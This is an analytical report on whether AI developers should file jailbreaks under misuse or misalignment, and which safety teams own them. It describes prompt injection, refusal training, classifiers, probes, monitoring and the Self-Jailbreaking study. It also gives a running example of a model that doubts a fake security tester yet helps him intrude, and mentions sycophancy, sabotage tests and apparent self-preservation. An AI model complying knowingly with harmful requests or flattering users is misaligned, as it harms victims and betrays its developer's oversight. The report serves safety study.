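# Jailbreaks as Misuse or Misalignment: How the Label Divides Work Between AI Safety Teams

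## Jailbreaks, misuse, misalignment and the teams that handle them

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train their models to refuse requests for things like weapon-making instructions or working malware, but users keep finding inputs that get past the training. Some jailbreaks work on only one request, while a universal jailbreak works on most requests in a forbidden area, which makes it far more useful to someone with a long project that requires many answers.

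MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has measured how jailbreaks change the rate of unsafe responses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems (models that anyone can download and run) on 264 harmful requests, first unaltered and then as jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The three smaller systems got worse by about 21 percentage points, while three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbroken requests, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The benchmark covers only known techniques and single messages, so it is a poor guide to what a patient attacker could get.

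People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which text from a third party hijacks the model. For instance, a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, and a stranger's text inside the email makes the assistant forward private files. Definitions of prompt injection vary. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, who distinguishes the two attacks by how the application works. An injection needs software that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, whereas a jailbreak targets the safety filters in the model itself. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* classifies prompt injections by attacker, calling them indirect when they come from a third party and direct when they come from the end user. The term is best kept for third-party attacks, in which the user is a victim and not, as in a jailbreak, the attacker.

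### Refusal training and the layers around it

A language model learns from a huge amount of text, some of it about virology or how computer networks work. This first stage doesn't teach the model to withhold what it has learned. Developers later teach it to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. If the raters prefer a refusal to a recipe for nerve gas, the model learns to refuse. Developers then extend refusal training with adversarial training, in which they construct their own jailbreaks and train the model to resist those too.

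Safety training gives a model a tendency to refuse but doesn't remove its dangerous knowledge. Removing the knowledge would be better, but Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) concede in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's long statement of its safety plans, that this has so far proved technically elusive and might damage legitimate uses. The tendency to refuse also doesn't hold in every situation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new ones. One crowd-sourcing effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The same assessment reports that attackers succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate.

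So developers put other defences around the model. "Safeguards" is the collective word for the defences against misuse, refusal training included.

The first safeguards are filters called classifiers, AI systems that read what goes into the model or what comes out and flag or block the dangerous parts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once, each watching for a particular kind of harm. When one flags something, Anthropic can stop the response or add instructions to steer the model. The difficulty is that classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (fragments of words) without using too much computing power or blocking innocent people. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents Anthropic's filters against universal jailbreaks, and much of the engineering it describes goes into reducing the computing power they need. A classifier that needs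 more computing power runs only on content that a less demanding check has already flagged. Other checks, known as probes, use the model's internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it works, and don't need to read the text separately.

Monitoring a month of messages from one account can reveal a harmful pattern that a single message would not, and a developer that spots the pattern can warn the user or close the account. Another kind of monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as effective for spotting flaws in a model's reasoning but sometimes unreliable, because models can learn misleading behaviour if developers train them to produce innocent-looking reasoning.

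Access limits, the bluntest layer, let a developer keep its most dangerous capabilities for vetted customers or restrict users who repeatedly set off the monitors. Developers combine layers in the hope that if one misses a request, another will catch it, which engineers call defence in depth. This approach depends on the developer running the model on its own machines. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters, monitoring or access limits, and can also retrain it to stop refusing.

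### Misuse, misalignment and whose wishes count

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose through an AI system, against the developer's wishes. Misalignment is harm that an AI system causes when it knows, in some stated sense, that its developer did not want it. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the human or the AI has the bad intent.

When developers say a model "knows" a request is harmful, they may mean only that its written reasoning contains that judgement, or that a measurement of its internal state shows it. Neither meaning requires believing that the model is conscious. The word needs care because these two kinds of evidence can conflict.

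Other definitions of misalignment are looser about whose wishes count. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes any propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. This matters a lot for jailbreaks, because several parties want different things from the same model. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* lists three "principals": Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on its model, and the end users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* has the same three under other names. It calls the operator a "developer", which is confusing because most writers on the subject reserve that word for the company that made the model.

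Suppose a firm sells network security testing software built on a model it rents from an AI developer. The developer does not want the model used for crime, and the firm wants a model that does not refuse whenever someone mentions a vulnerability. One of the firm's users wants to break into a competitor's files. If the model helps, it goes against the developer's wishes and probably gets the firm into trouble too.

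OpenAI handles such conflicts with a "chain of command", in which each instruction has a level of authority and the higher level prevails. For example, a user who asks for help making a bomb cannot override the safety boundaries against it. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) also identifies the risk in a jailbreak. Under "harmful instructions", it warns that the assistant might cause harm "by simply following user or developer instructions". A jailbroken model fails by doing exactly what the user wants, so it is misaligned only by the standards of the company that trained it. Anyone who classifies a jailbreak as misalignment has therefore already chosen to judge the model by the developer's wishes.

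### The teams

Outsiders know about safety teams mainly from company web pages, blog posts and job advertisements. These describe what a team is for, but seldom explain who is assigned a particular failure or how many people are available to deal with it.

A safeguards team builds and tests defences against harmful users. Anthropic's Safeguards team writes the usage policy, tests models against it before release, runs the classifiers and takes action against accounts. It also has a say in training through discussions with the fine-tuning teams, which adjust the model's behaviour, about what the model should and should not do. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a group within the team investigates real cases of misuse, bans the accounts involved and uses the findings to improve classifiers and policies. Google's counterpart is the Frontier Safety Mitigation team, which a job advertisement,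 *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026), places inside Gemini Safety. That team defends against cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. The work includes classifiers, strikes against persistent offenders, and red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find weaknesses.

Alignment teams study whether a model's own behaviour and aims match what its developer intends. Google DeepMind's is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals people at nearly all mental work.) Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the team focuses on more severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of the company does. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the team's work, which includes methods for reading chains of thought and tests of whether a model would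 commit sabotage if given a realistic chance. The team also investigates whether malign intent lay behind suspicious behaviour, which it calls model forensics. In one case a model had seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and the investigators traced this to ambiguous instructions.

Dangerous-capability testers have the narrower job of finding out what a model could do for an attacker if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, stress-tests systems "to understand the full extent of their current capabilities". The results matter because developers publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities trigger which protections. A model that reaches a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability written into the framework, must get stronger protections. Shah and colleagues distinguish capability tests, which show whether a model needs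 defences, from red teaming, which shows whether its existing defences are enough.

Finally, security teams protect the developer's own systems. Their best-known task in AI is to prevent the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), for instance by limiting how many employees can access them.

The division of work between these teams changes over time, so a team's name is weak evidence of what its members do. In early 2025, Frontier Safety, the work on Google's safety framework, was still one of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team's two themes. *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (Shah, 2025) listed both defences against misuse and monitors for deceptive models among the team's goals for the year. Shah and Farquhar report that by July 2026 Frontier Safety had spread across a huge number of teams at Google. Meanwhile, the alignment team's interpretability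 researchers, who study what goes on inside models, had helped to build the misuse defences in Google's products.

### One event, several possible owners

Suppose a user tells a model that he is an authorised security tester and asks for help breaking into a company's network. Before answering, the model writes in its reasoning that the claim is not credible, because the user has offered no sign of the company's permission and the request looks like preparation for a crime. It then gives him the help he asked for anyway.

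This is a jailbreak, since the user's input got the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. It is also a case of knowing compliance, in which a model carries out a harmful request although its reasoning or internal state shows that it recognised the harm. (Had the model believed the story, it would have been a deceived model, which is a different case.)

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak attached, to open-weight models that had received extra training in mathematics, science or programming. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, but after the extra training they did so 60% to 95% of the time. In many of those failures, the model reasoned its way into complying, sometimes by assuming that the user was a security professional testing defences, though nobody had told it so. In more than 85% of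 these cases, its reasoning had first correctly identified the request as harmful.

Yong and Bach's experiment does not match the running example exactly. Their models made up the excuse themselves, and measurements of the models' internals suggest that the request then registered as less harmful than before, so it may be too strong to say that the models "knew" it was harmful when they complied. In the running example, the user supplies the excuse and the model rejects it, which leaves less room for that reading. Yong and Bach's models were also fairly small, and as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning in the training data were enough to bring one of them back to refusing over 95% of the time. The experiment shows that a model can both recognise harm and help with it, but not how often this happens in the large commercial models of late 2026.

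The remits quoted above don't settle which team should handle this event, so what follows is inference from them. A safeguards team has the obvious claim, because the event involves a user with bad intentions, a false cover story and a likely victim. Google's job advertisement *AI Cybersecurity Team Lead, DeepMind* describes a "cyberattack safety team" whose job is to prevent malicious misuse through both the model's training and the classifiers outside it, and that description covers this event. The team would want to know why no filter caught the answer and whether the same story works for other users. But it could also point out that the model didn't need better detection, since it had already detected the problem. Why the model went on regardless is a question about its behaviour, which other people study.

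The alignment researchers might well agree. An old recruitment post, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment*, described the failure its Alignment Team worked on as an AI system that "knowingly acts against the wishes of its designers", which fits the example closely. The forensics Shah and Farquhar describe is the natural way to investigate it. Yet the same researchers could send the case back, because the model had no plan of its own and hid nothing. It is a present-day model that gave in to a persistent customer over an ordinary crime, and a team that exists for graver harms from more capable systems may reasonably have other priorities.

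Capability testers would focus on how good the help was. If the model gave advice found in any textbook, they have little to report. If it produced a working route into a defended network, they have a finding that could put the model above a capability threshold, but that finding would be about the model's skill at intrusion and would not explain its willingness to help. Security staff could correctly say that nobody attacked their systems, but they are also the people most likely to know how a real tester proves permission. A scheme that gave vetted professionals separate access would make an unsupported claim in a chat window useless. The people who retrain the model are often on a separate fine-tuning team, so none of these four teams may end up making the repair.

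A jailbreak transcript is the same whether the developer labels it misuse or misalignment, but the label could determine which team has to act on it and which part of a published safety framework applies, if any. It could also determine whether the next tests count harmful answers or look for a gap between what the model recognised and what it did. The question is how much the label really affects ownership, testing and the use of the frameworks. The case for misuse comes first because it is older and simpler.

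## The case for filing jailbreaks under misuse

Google DeepMind files jailbreaks under misuse, for reasons Shah and colleagues explained in their April 2025 safety plan. The plan covers severe harm, meaning incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity, and groups the ways it could happen into four areas.

Two of these are misuse and misalignment. In the plan's wording, the user in misuse "intentionally instructs" the system to cause harm, as when a hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure. A misaligned system "knowingly causes harm", for instance by giving answers that survive human checking although it knows they are wrong. Mistakes are harms the system didn't foresee. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions between many people, organisations and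 AI systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues group harms that call for similar countermeasures, rather than sorting them by subject, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. They therefore distinguish misuse from misalignment by which actor has the bad intent. If it's a person, the developer can check identities, close accounts or withhold access. Those measures do little about a model with bad aims, which the developer has to address through training and supervision. Shah and colleagues also argue that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment on a given input, whereas misuse depends on the wider setting, such as who is asking and what they plan to do with the answer.

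By this test, most jailbreaks belong under misuse. For example, the fake security tester described earlier got help breaking into a network from a model that had written that it didn't believe him. He intended the harm, and the model wasn't pursuing a goal of its own. The definition of misalignment arguably fits too, since the model knew what it was helping with, in the very broad sense of "know" that Shah and colleagues use. They accept this overlap, describing their four areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and saying that a mixed case should get countermeasures from each area it touches. Their example is a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its weights.

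Filing jailbreaks under misuse is therefore a practical judgement about where the work belongs. The plan puts jailbreak resistance in its misuse chapter, although its misalignment chapter also covers adversarial training.

### A jailbreak's route through the misuse chapter

Work on the fake tester's jailbreak would begin with threat modelling, long before he opened a chat window. Staff write down who might attack, what resources they would have, and what they would do with the model's help. Staff then use this to set the capability thresholds, judging how much access to the model would add to what existing tools already allow.

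Capability evaluations then measure how close the model is to a threshold. Some are multiple-choice tests, and others have the model attempt the activity itself or have people attempt a difficult task with its help. These are all proxies, because nobody can ethically test whether an amateur with a chatbot would build a biological weapon. The testers also have to try about as hard as a motivated attacker would, though how much effort is enough remains an open question. Shah and colleagues cite one group that raised a model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times, using techniques that included better tools and written reasoning.

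If the model does badly even then, the developer can write an "inability" safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Here the developer would argue that the model isn't good enough at network intrusion to matter, so the fake tester's success doesn't call for stronger defences.

If the model does well, the developer needs refusal training, which the plan calls "harmlessness post-training". A model that refused everything would be harmless but useless, so the training must teach the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and to reliably refuse the harmful ones. The fake tester's model could make the distinction but failed to refuse. Shah and colleagues report evidence that this kind of training doesn't go very deep. One study they cite describes it as a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already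 had, and another found that it mostly changes how an answer begins.

In the subsection on jailbreak resistance, Shah and colleagues concede that developers may never be able to train a model to resist every jailbreak, and much of the misuse case depends on this point. The evidence comes mainly from image recognition, where researchers have spent a decade and written more than 9,000 papers on a similar weakness. Anyone with full access to an image classifier's internals can still find pictures that fool it. The comparison slightly overstates the weakness of commercial chatbots, whose users don't have that access. But Shah and colleagues add a second difficulty that doesn't depend on access. Finding the worst possible text input is so hard that a team that finds no jailbreaks may have searched badly, so a developer couldn't easily tell whether it had fixed the weakness.

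A developer therefore can't rest its safety case on refusal training alone, and the rest of the chapter covers safeguards outside the model. Monitoring can use information that the model lacks when it answers, such as the account's history or what other users have been asking. When a monitor flags the fake tester, the developer can switch him to a weaker model instead of stopping him at once. If he doesn't notice, staff learn more about what he is after. Shah and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of monitor, but concede that researchers haven't measured how much the combination helps.

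Access restrictions would probably have been the most effective defense against this jailbreak. The plan describes a separate permission check that runs when someone requests a dual-use capability, meaning one with both legitimate and harmful uses. It checks whether the user has passed a review. Manipulating the model doesn't help, because the decision is made outside the model. Google applied a stricter version of this idea in September 2026. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that a select group of trusted cyber defenders got it first, through what Google calls the Fairwind Program.

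Finally, a red team attacks all the defences together. It picks an assumption in the safety case (say, that the classifiers detect questions about a key step in making a weapon) and tries to show that it is false. If the red team succeeds, the developer has to decide whether the safety case still holds without that assumption. Real attackers may spend far more time than the company does, so red-teamers get advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the defences or more lenient filters. Shah and colleagues also want red-teamers kept separate from the people who built the defences, because the two groups might otherwise share blind spots. Red-teaming shows how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but nobody has a good method for turning that into a number a company could use to decide whether to release the model.

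No step in this sequence requires knowing why the model helped. Refusal is one of several barriers, and a successful jailbreak means that someone got past it.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind carries out the misuse half of the plan through its Frontier Safety Framework. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts it as the third safety framework adopted by a frontier AI company. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, is the latest of the four versions that Google DeepMind lists. In the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), footnotes to the misuse and misalignment safeguards refer readers to the plan's corresponding chapters.

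The framework's main thresholds are "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without further protection may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For misuse, the framework sets these levels in three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks that Google DeepMind would expect additional severe harm. Alert thresholds are meant to be reached earlier, so that staff have time to prepare.

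Version 3.1 adds lower thresholds, called "Tracked Capability Levels", for harm that is significant but not severe. Among the misuse domains, only weapons has one.

Once a model reaches either kind of misuse threshold, Google DeepMind develops and tests safeguards for that capability. These can include refusal training, monitoring, detecting and patching jailbreaks, checking users' identities, and bug bounties for outsiders who report weaknesses. The model can be released externally only after a governance body judges the remaining risk acceptable, and for a critical level that body must also have a safety case.

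Assessors use jailbreak resistance as evidence in this "residual risk assessment", with no fixed pass mark. Google DeepMind gives the example of a test in which the refusal rate and jailbreak resistance together imply that attackers are unlikely to get round the safeguards. Assessors can also consider the size of the release, how often people have tried this kind of misuse before, and what rival models offer. If another company's public model is just as capable and less well protected, releasing Google's adds less risk. This is a reasonable account of what one release changes, but it also means that a careless competitor can lower the standard Google's defences have to meet.

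Misalignment has a separate section, which it shares with the risk that AI will speed up AI research.

| | Misuse | AI research and misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest threshold | Significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the model might significantly undermine human control |
| Releases covered | External only | External, and high-risk use inside Google |
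| Typical safeguards | Refusal training, monitoring, jailbreak patching, identity checks | Limits on what the model can do, monitoring, audits, alignment training |
| History considered | Past attempts at misuse | Past incidents, and the model's own propensity to cause them |

The last row matters most for jailbreaks. Google DeepMind lists a model's propensity (its tendency to behave badly) as a factor only in the misalignment assessment. In the misuse assessment, a model's tendency to help the fake tester would count as a low refusal rate, which indicates a weak defence.

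The separation isn't complete, because the misalignment safeguards can include measures against large-scale misuse, and their tests check whether an outside attacker or the model itself could get round the defences. But Google has kept the filing for its newest models. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) puts its jailbreak tests in a chapter called "Misuse Safeguards" and its alignment assessment in one called "Loss of Control". These headings show where Google reports each kind of result, but they are weaker evidence of who ran the tests.

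### What a human adversary changes

The best argument for the misuse label is that jailbreakers are people who learn. When a developer blocks one approach, they look for another and share what they find. Other industries have long dealt with opponents like this, and Shah and colleagues borrow freely from them. Their most instructive example is banking. American banks had to report transactions over $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts, and the authorities eventually made the splitting itself a crime. The equivalent for AI is to penalise attempts to jailbreak a model, whether or not they work, and some developers already ban users who break their rules. A ban can't stop someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, and a determined attacker may open another account. But it does target the person who is adapting, whereas retraining the model leaves that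 person free to try again.

Defending against jailbreaks is continuous work, more like fraud prevention than a research project. It needs people to read reports from outsiders and sometimes pay for them. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5. A safeguards team that already investigates accounts and updates classifiers can use these reports immediately.

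The second argument is that developers can measure a defence by how much an attacker must spend to beat it. A filter doesn't have to be perfect if getting past it costs more than the attacker can spend. FAR.AI, which stress-tests AI systems, tried to measure this cost in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It built an automated attack toolkit, ran several hundred thousand prompts against a selection of models, and worked out what someone with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models, and Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

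A price in dollars is much more useful to a safeguards team than knowing that someone has jailbroken the model, since that eventually happens to nearly every model. The team can compare the price with what a criminal stands to gain, or use it to check whether a new filter was worth the money. But a better toolkit could suddenly lower the price, and it covers only finding a jailbreak. Whoever finds one can share it, and others can then use it for free until the developer patches it. Even so, it's hard to imagine a similar price for a model's own bad motives, since no outside party is paying for the attempts.

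Third, the misuse approach directs spending to the models that can do the most damage. Defences are expensive and get in the way of legitimate users, so Shah and colleagues want to know whether a model is dangerous before they add heavy protections. Two models might comply with the fake tester equally often, and so have the same attack success rate, but it makes sense to spend far more on defences for the one that is better at breaking into networks.

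Defenders of the misuse label could also make more of the fact that it lets staff act without first deciding what the model knew. A filter that catches the answer stops the fake tester whether the model believed his story or saw through it and answered anyway. This makes the label quick to apply during an attack. However, the user's intent can be just as hard to establish as the model's knowledge. A curious student and a criminal may send identical messages, and a researcher who jailbreaks a model to report the flaw intends no harm, so strictly speaking that jailbreak isn't misuse.

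### Defences outside the model

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar (2023), writing from outside the companies, took the argument further. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, they argued that it was a mistake to expect training to stop people who intend harm. By "model alignment" they mean reinforcement learning from human feedback and similar methods, which this report groups under refusal training, and not the wider study of what models aim at.

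Narayanan and colleagues credit this training with largely solving an earlier problem. Chatbots regularly produced offensive text for users who had done nothing to provoke it, and no company could sell them to the general public. Jailbreaks, by contrast, don't happen by accident, so they conclude that developers can fairly disclaim some of the responsibility for what follows. They think it silly to blame the company if a user tricks a chatbot into insulting him. That argument is persuasive when the user is the only person affected, but less so for the fake tester, whose victim is a firm that never used the chatbot.

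The essay calls refusal training pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget. A government can build its own model. A fraudster can pay someone to retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing, and research in 2023 already suggested that the same was possible with closed models. Since models without refusals will exist whatever careful developers do, society has to protect the places where attackers use them, such as social media and software with security holes. Refusal training is still worth having against casual wrongdoers, like a teenager who wants help with bullying, because it raises the effort required, and the company running the chatbot can add its own checks.

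Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, attribute the problem to missing context. The malicious part of a phishing email is the page it links to, which the model never sees. The email itself is ordinary, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, an accurate summary of a news story can become disinformation when someone puts it in a misleading context. They recommend placing the main defences outside the model, in email scanners for example, and reviewing accounts afterwards, when a reviewer can look at hundreds of requests together and sometimes at the resulting attack.

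This second argument is mainly about misuse that never triggers a refusal. Narayanan and Kapoor set jailbreaks aside as "potentially fixable", though Shah and colleagues were less hopeful a year later. The argument supports filing jailbreaks under misuse only indirectly. If a lot of harmful use needs no jailbreak, a team that only hardens the model will miss it. The people who watch accounts will see both kinds of misuse, so it makes sense for them to handle jailbreaks too.

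On balance, later results weaken the 2023 essay's pessimism and support its advice, because the layers that developers have added are mostly the kind it recommended. Its argument explicitly left out filters that run as separate models, and developers have since put a great deal of work into these, including Anthropic's classifiers. If a small budget were still enough to defeat any product, the FAR.AI researchers should have broken through every product they tested, but they didn't. "Pointless" is therefore too strong a word for the best-defended systems of 2026 as a whole. The leaderboard's prices don't separate the effect of the filters from that of refusal training, so they can't show that training alone has become a serious obstacle to a determined attacker. A filter built from a language model can also have universal jailbreaks of its own, which is one reason Shah and colleagues keep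 human reviewers on their list of monitors.

The point about open-weight models has held up better. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that the safeguards on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, were brittle. People with little skill can reuse a single fixed attack across many requests, and nobody can patch copies that others have already downloaded. An attacker who faces a strong filter at one company can switch to a model like this if it is capable enough for the task. Open-weight models will be capable enough for more tasks as they approach the capabilities of closed ones. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own plan, which they say won't reduce the risk much unless every frontier developer takes part.

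### Harms below the threshold

The main objection to filing jailbreaks under misuse is that, if serious defensive work begins only when a model reaches a capability threshold, it isn't clear who has to deal with jailbreaks that do ordinary damage.

In their plan, Shah and colleagues don't count a harm as severe if it happens regularly. They also report that most publicly known misuse consists of things like deepfakes of politicians and scam calls that impersonate someone, which happen regularly. So the misuse chapter, read strictly, doesn't cover the misuse that people actually suffer. For lesser risks they favour an "observe and mitigate" approach, in which a company takes some precautions, releases the technology in stages and tightens its defences as problems appear. That approach is sensible for fraud that the company can detect and stop, but it doesn't identify who should do the observing.

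Version 3.1 of the framework has a critical level for cyberattacks but no tracked level. If the fake tester's model gave him competent but unremarkable help and reached no threshold in any other domain, Google DeepMind would consider the model an acceptable risk under the framework, though the firm whose network he entered might disagree.

Google DeepMind can answer that the framework is only one part of its safety practice and that other policies cover less serious risks. When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it applied safeguards before models reached the critical levels, as part of its normal development process. The tracked levels also bring some lesser harms into the formal system. The framework's limits therefore don't show that everyday jailbreaks are neglected at Google, but the framework doesn't make clear who must work on them. Its governance section states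 that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but names no team.

Companies lack a common way to rank the jailbreaks they find. Some jailbreaks unlock only minor bad behaviour, while others make a model much more dangerous. When Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks of Fable 5, it noted that no agreed scale existed. Without one, staff have little basis for deciding which of the lesser jailbreaks need fixing and which can wait.

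The objection is a good one, but it applies more to capability thresholds than to the misuse label. Thresholds are standard in the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' safety frameworks by an AI evaluation group, lists them first among the components the frameworks share. Moving the fake tester's case to misalignment wouldn't help at Google, because the misalignment section of its framework has its own threshold, and a model can give in to a liar without being good at stealth. A developer could close the gap by making one team responsible for every breach of its usage policy, whatever the model's capabilities. Anthropic's Safeguards team has a job fairly close to that.

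## The case for filing jailbreaks under misalignment

A jailbreak can be misuse and also be something else. Google DeepMind files jailbreaks under misuse, but its risk areas overlap, and its own definition of misalignment seems to fit many of the same events. The argument goes like this:

1. An AI system is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent.
2. A jailbroken model can cause harm.
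3. That harm goes against the developer's intent, since the developer trained the model to refuse.
4. The model can know all this.
5. So a jailbreak can be misalignment, whatever the user had in mind.

The fake security tester's case appears to satisfy every step, since the model wrote that it didn't believe his story and then helped him anyway. His bad intent makes the event misuse, but it doesn't change what the model had already concluded.

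Researchers connected jailbreaks with alignment well before Google published its plan. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) blamed jailbreaks partly on competing objectives. Training rewards a model both for following instructions and for staying harmless, and some requests make those goals conflict. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model that behaves well for ordinary users also behaves well for someone who is trying to break it. Many people in the field still connect jailbreaks with alignment. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, write that jailbreak research is "primarily motivated by concerns about model misalignment", since a jailbreak tests whether a model departs from its intended behaviour. By that standard every successful jailbreak is misalignment, but so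 is every bug. The claim is worth arguing about because of the word "knowingly", which excludes ordinary bugs.

### Harm and the developer's intent

Helping the fake tester break in can count as misalignment even though, in a chat, the model only writes text and the user does the damage. Shah and colleagues ask only whether a system "produces outputs that cause harm", and some of their own examples of misalignment cause harm through a person. In sycophancy, for example, an assistant praises a weak argument because the user has said he likes it, which does no damage until somebody relies on the praise. If sycophancy counts, help with a break-in should too. The objection that the user caused the harm is even weaker when the model is an agent that carries out the intrusion itself. The objection does apply when the answer was useless, because refusal training has failed but nobody has come to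 harm.

Security testing makes the developer's intent harder to determine. The developer wants the model to help real testers with intrusions, but not a stranger whose claim to have permission is this weak. So the model has to know both that hacking can hurt people and that the developer wouldn't want it to help with this particular request. Most experiments measure only whether a model recognises harm, which is simpler.

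Shah and colleagues define misalignment more broadly than deception. In a footnote, they explicitly include models that cause harm without trying to conceal it. Under that definition, alignment researchers can't send a jailbreak case back on the grounds that the model hid nothing.

### What it takes for a model to know

In the same footnote, Shah and colleagues concede that the plan relies on a "very expansive notion" of knowledge. They call a model's behaviour misaligned if its outputs cause harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it has to be present somewhere in the system or in its training. The factor counts as known if researchers could train a probe to predict it from the model's internal activations, even if the model can't put it into words. Shah and colleagues compare this to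 a person's unconscious biases, which affect behaviour even if the person can't describe them.

Extrinsic reasons lie outside the system. In the plan's example, an AI makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the AI. The joke does harm because the AI had no access to that fact, so it is a mistake and not misalignment.

This is far from the everyday meaning of "know". A lending system that marks down applicants from a minority group would count as knowing if some part of it responds to their status. A trading model would also count if training had rewarded it for undetected insider trading, even if it had come to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate.

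Many jailbreaks fit a definition this broad. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that simple probes on a model's activations resisted a fixed set of jailbreaks about as well as separately trained classifiers did. The jailbreaks concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a probe can detect the harm in the model's activations during a jailbreak, then on Google's account the model knew about it, even if its written reasoning never mentioned harm.

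The definition may even cover too much. Every jailbreak exploits some weakness in the model or its training that the designers wouldn't endorse. If that weakness counts as the "intrinsic reason" for the harmful answer, nearly all jailbreaks are misalignment, including those in which the model didn't detect the harm. It's hard to find wording in the plan that rules out this reading, but it would make the word "knowingly" almost redundant. A more sensible reading, which experiments can at least test, is that the model must carry the information that the request is harmful and help anyway.

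Not every probe can test this, though. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. The probes had probably learned superficial patterns in the prompts. A probe that reacts to alarming vocabulary reveals little about whether the model has detected a danger. The evidence is stronger when the signal remains reliable on new data, and stronger still when changing the signal also changes the model's judgement.

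### Crossing the user's intent with the model's knowledge

These cases can be sorted by whether the user means harm and whether the model recognises it. The teams in the table below are inferred from their published remits, and no developer publishes such a table.

| | The model recognises the harm | The model doesn't recognise the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The user means harm | Misuse and misalignment: the model disbelieves the fake tester and helps him. Safeguards team and alignment team. | Misuse only: the model believes the fake tester and helps him. Safeguards team. |
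| The user means no harm | Misalignment only: the model gives a trusting user an answer it knows is wrong. Alignment team. | Mistake: the model passes off a joke about putting glue on pizza as cooking advice. Whoever improves the model or product. |

The deceived model is the least obvious entry. Suppose the fake tester tells a much better story, with a forged letter of permission, and the model believes it. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, this is misuse only. The model has made a mistake in the ordinary sense, but they reserve that category for harm that the user "did not ask for or intend", and the fake tester intended all of it. This is sensible, because whether he has permission is a fact outside the model, like the funeral, and work on the model's aims would not reveal it. A safeguards team could help by checking permission outside the chat.

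If a company red-teamer sends the same messages as the fake tester, there is no misuse, but the model has behaved the same way. This is probably the best practical argument for the misalignment label, because an alignment researcher can study what the model recognised and did without knowing anything about the user.

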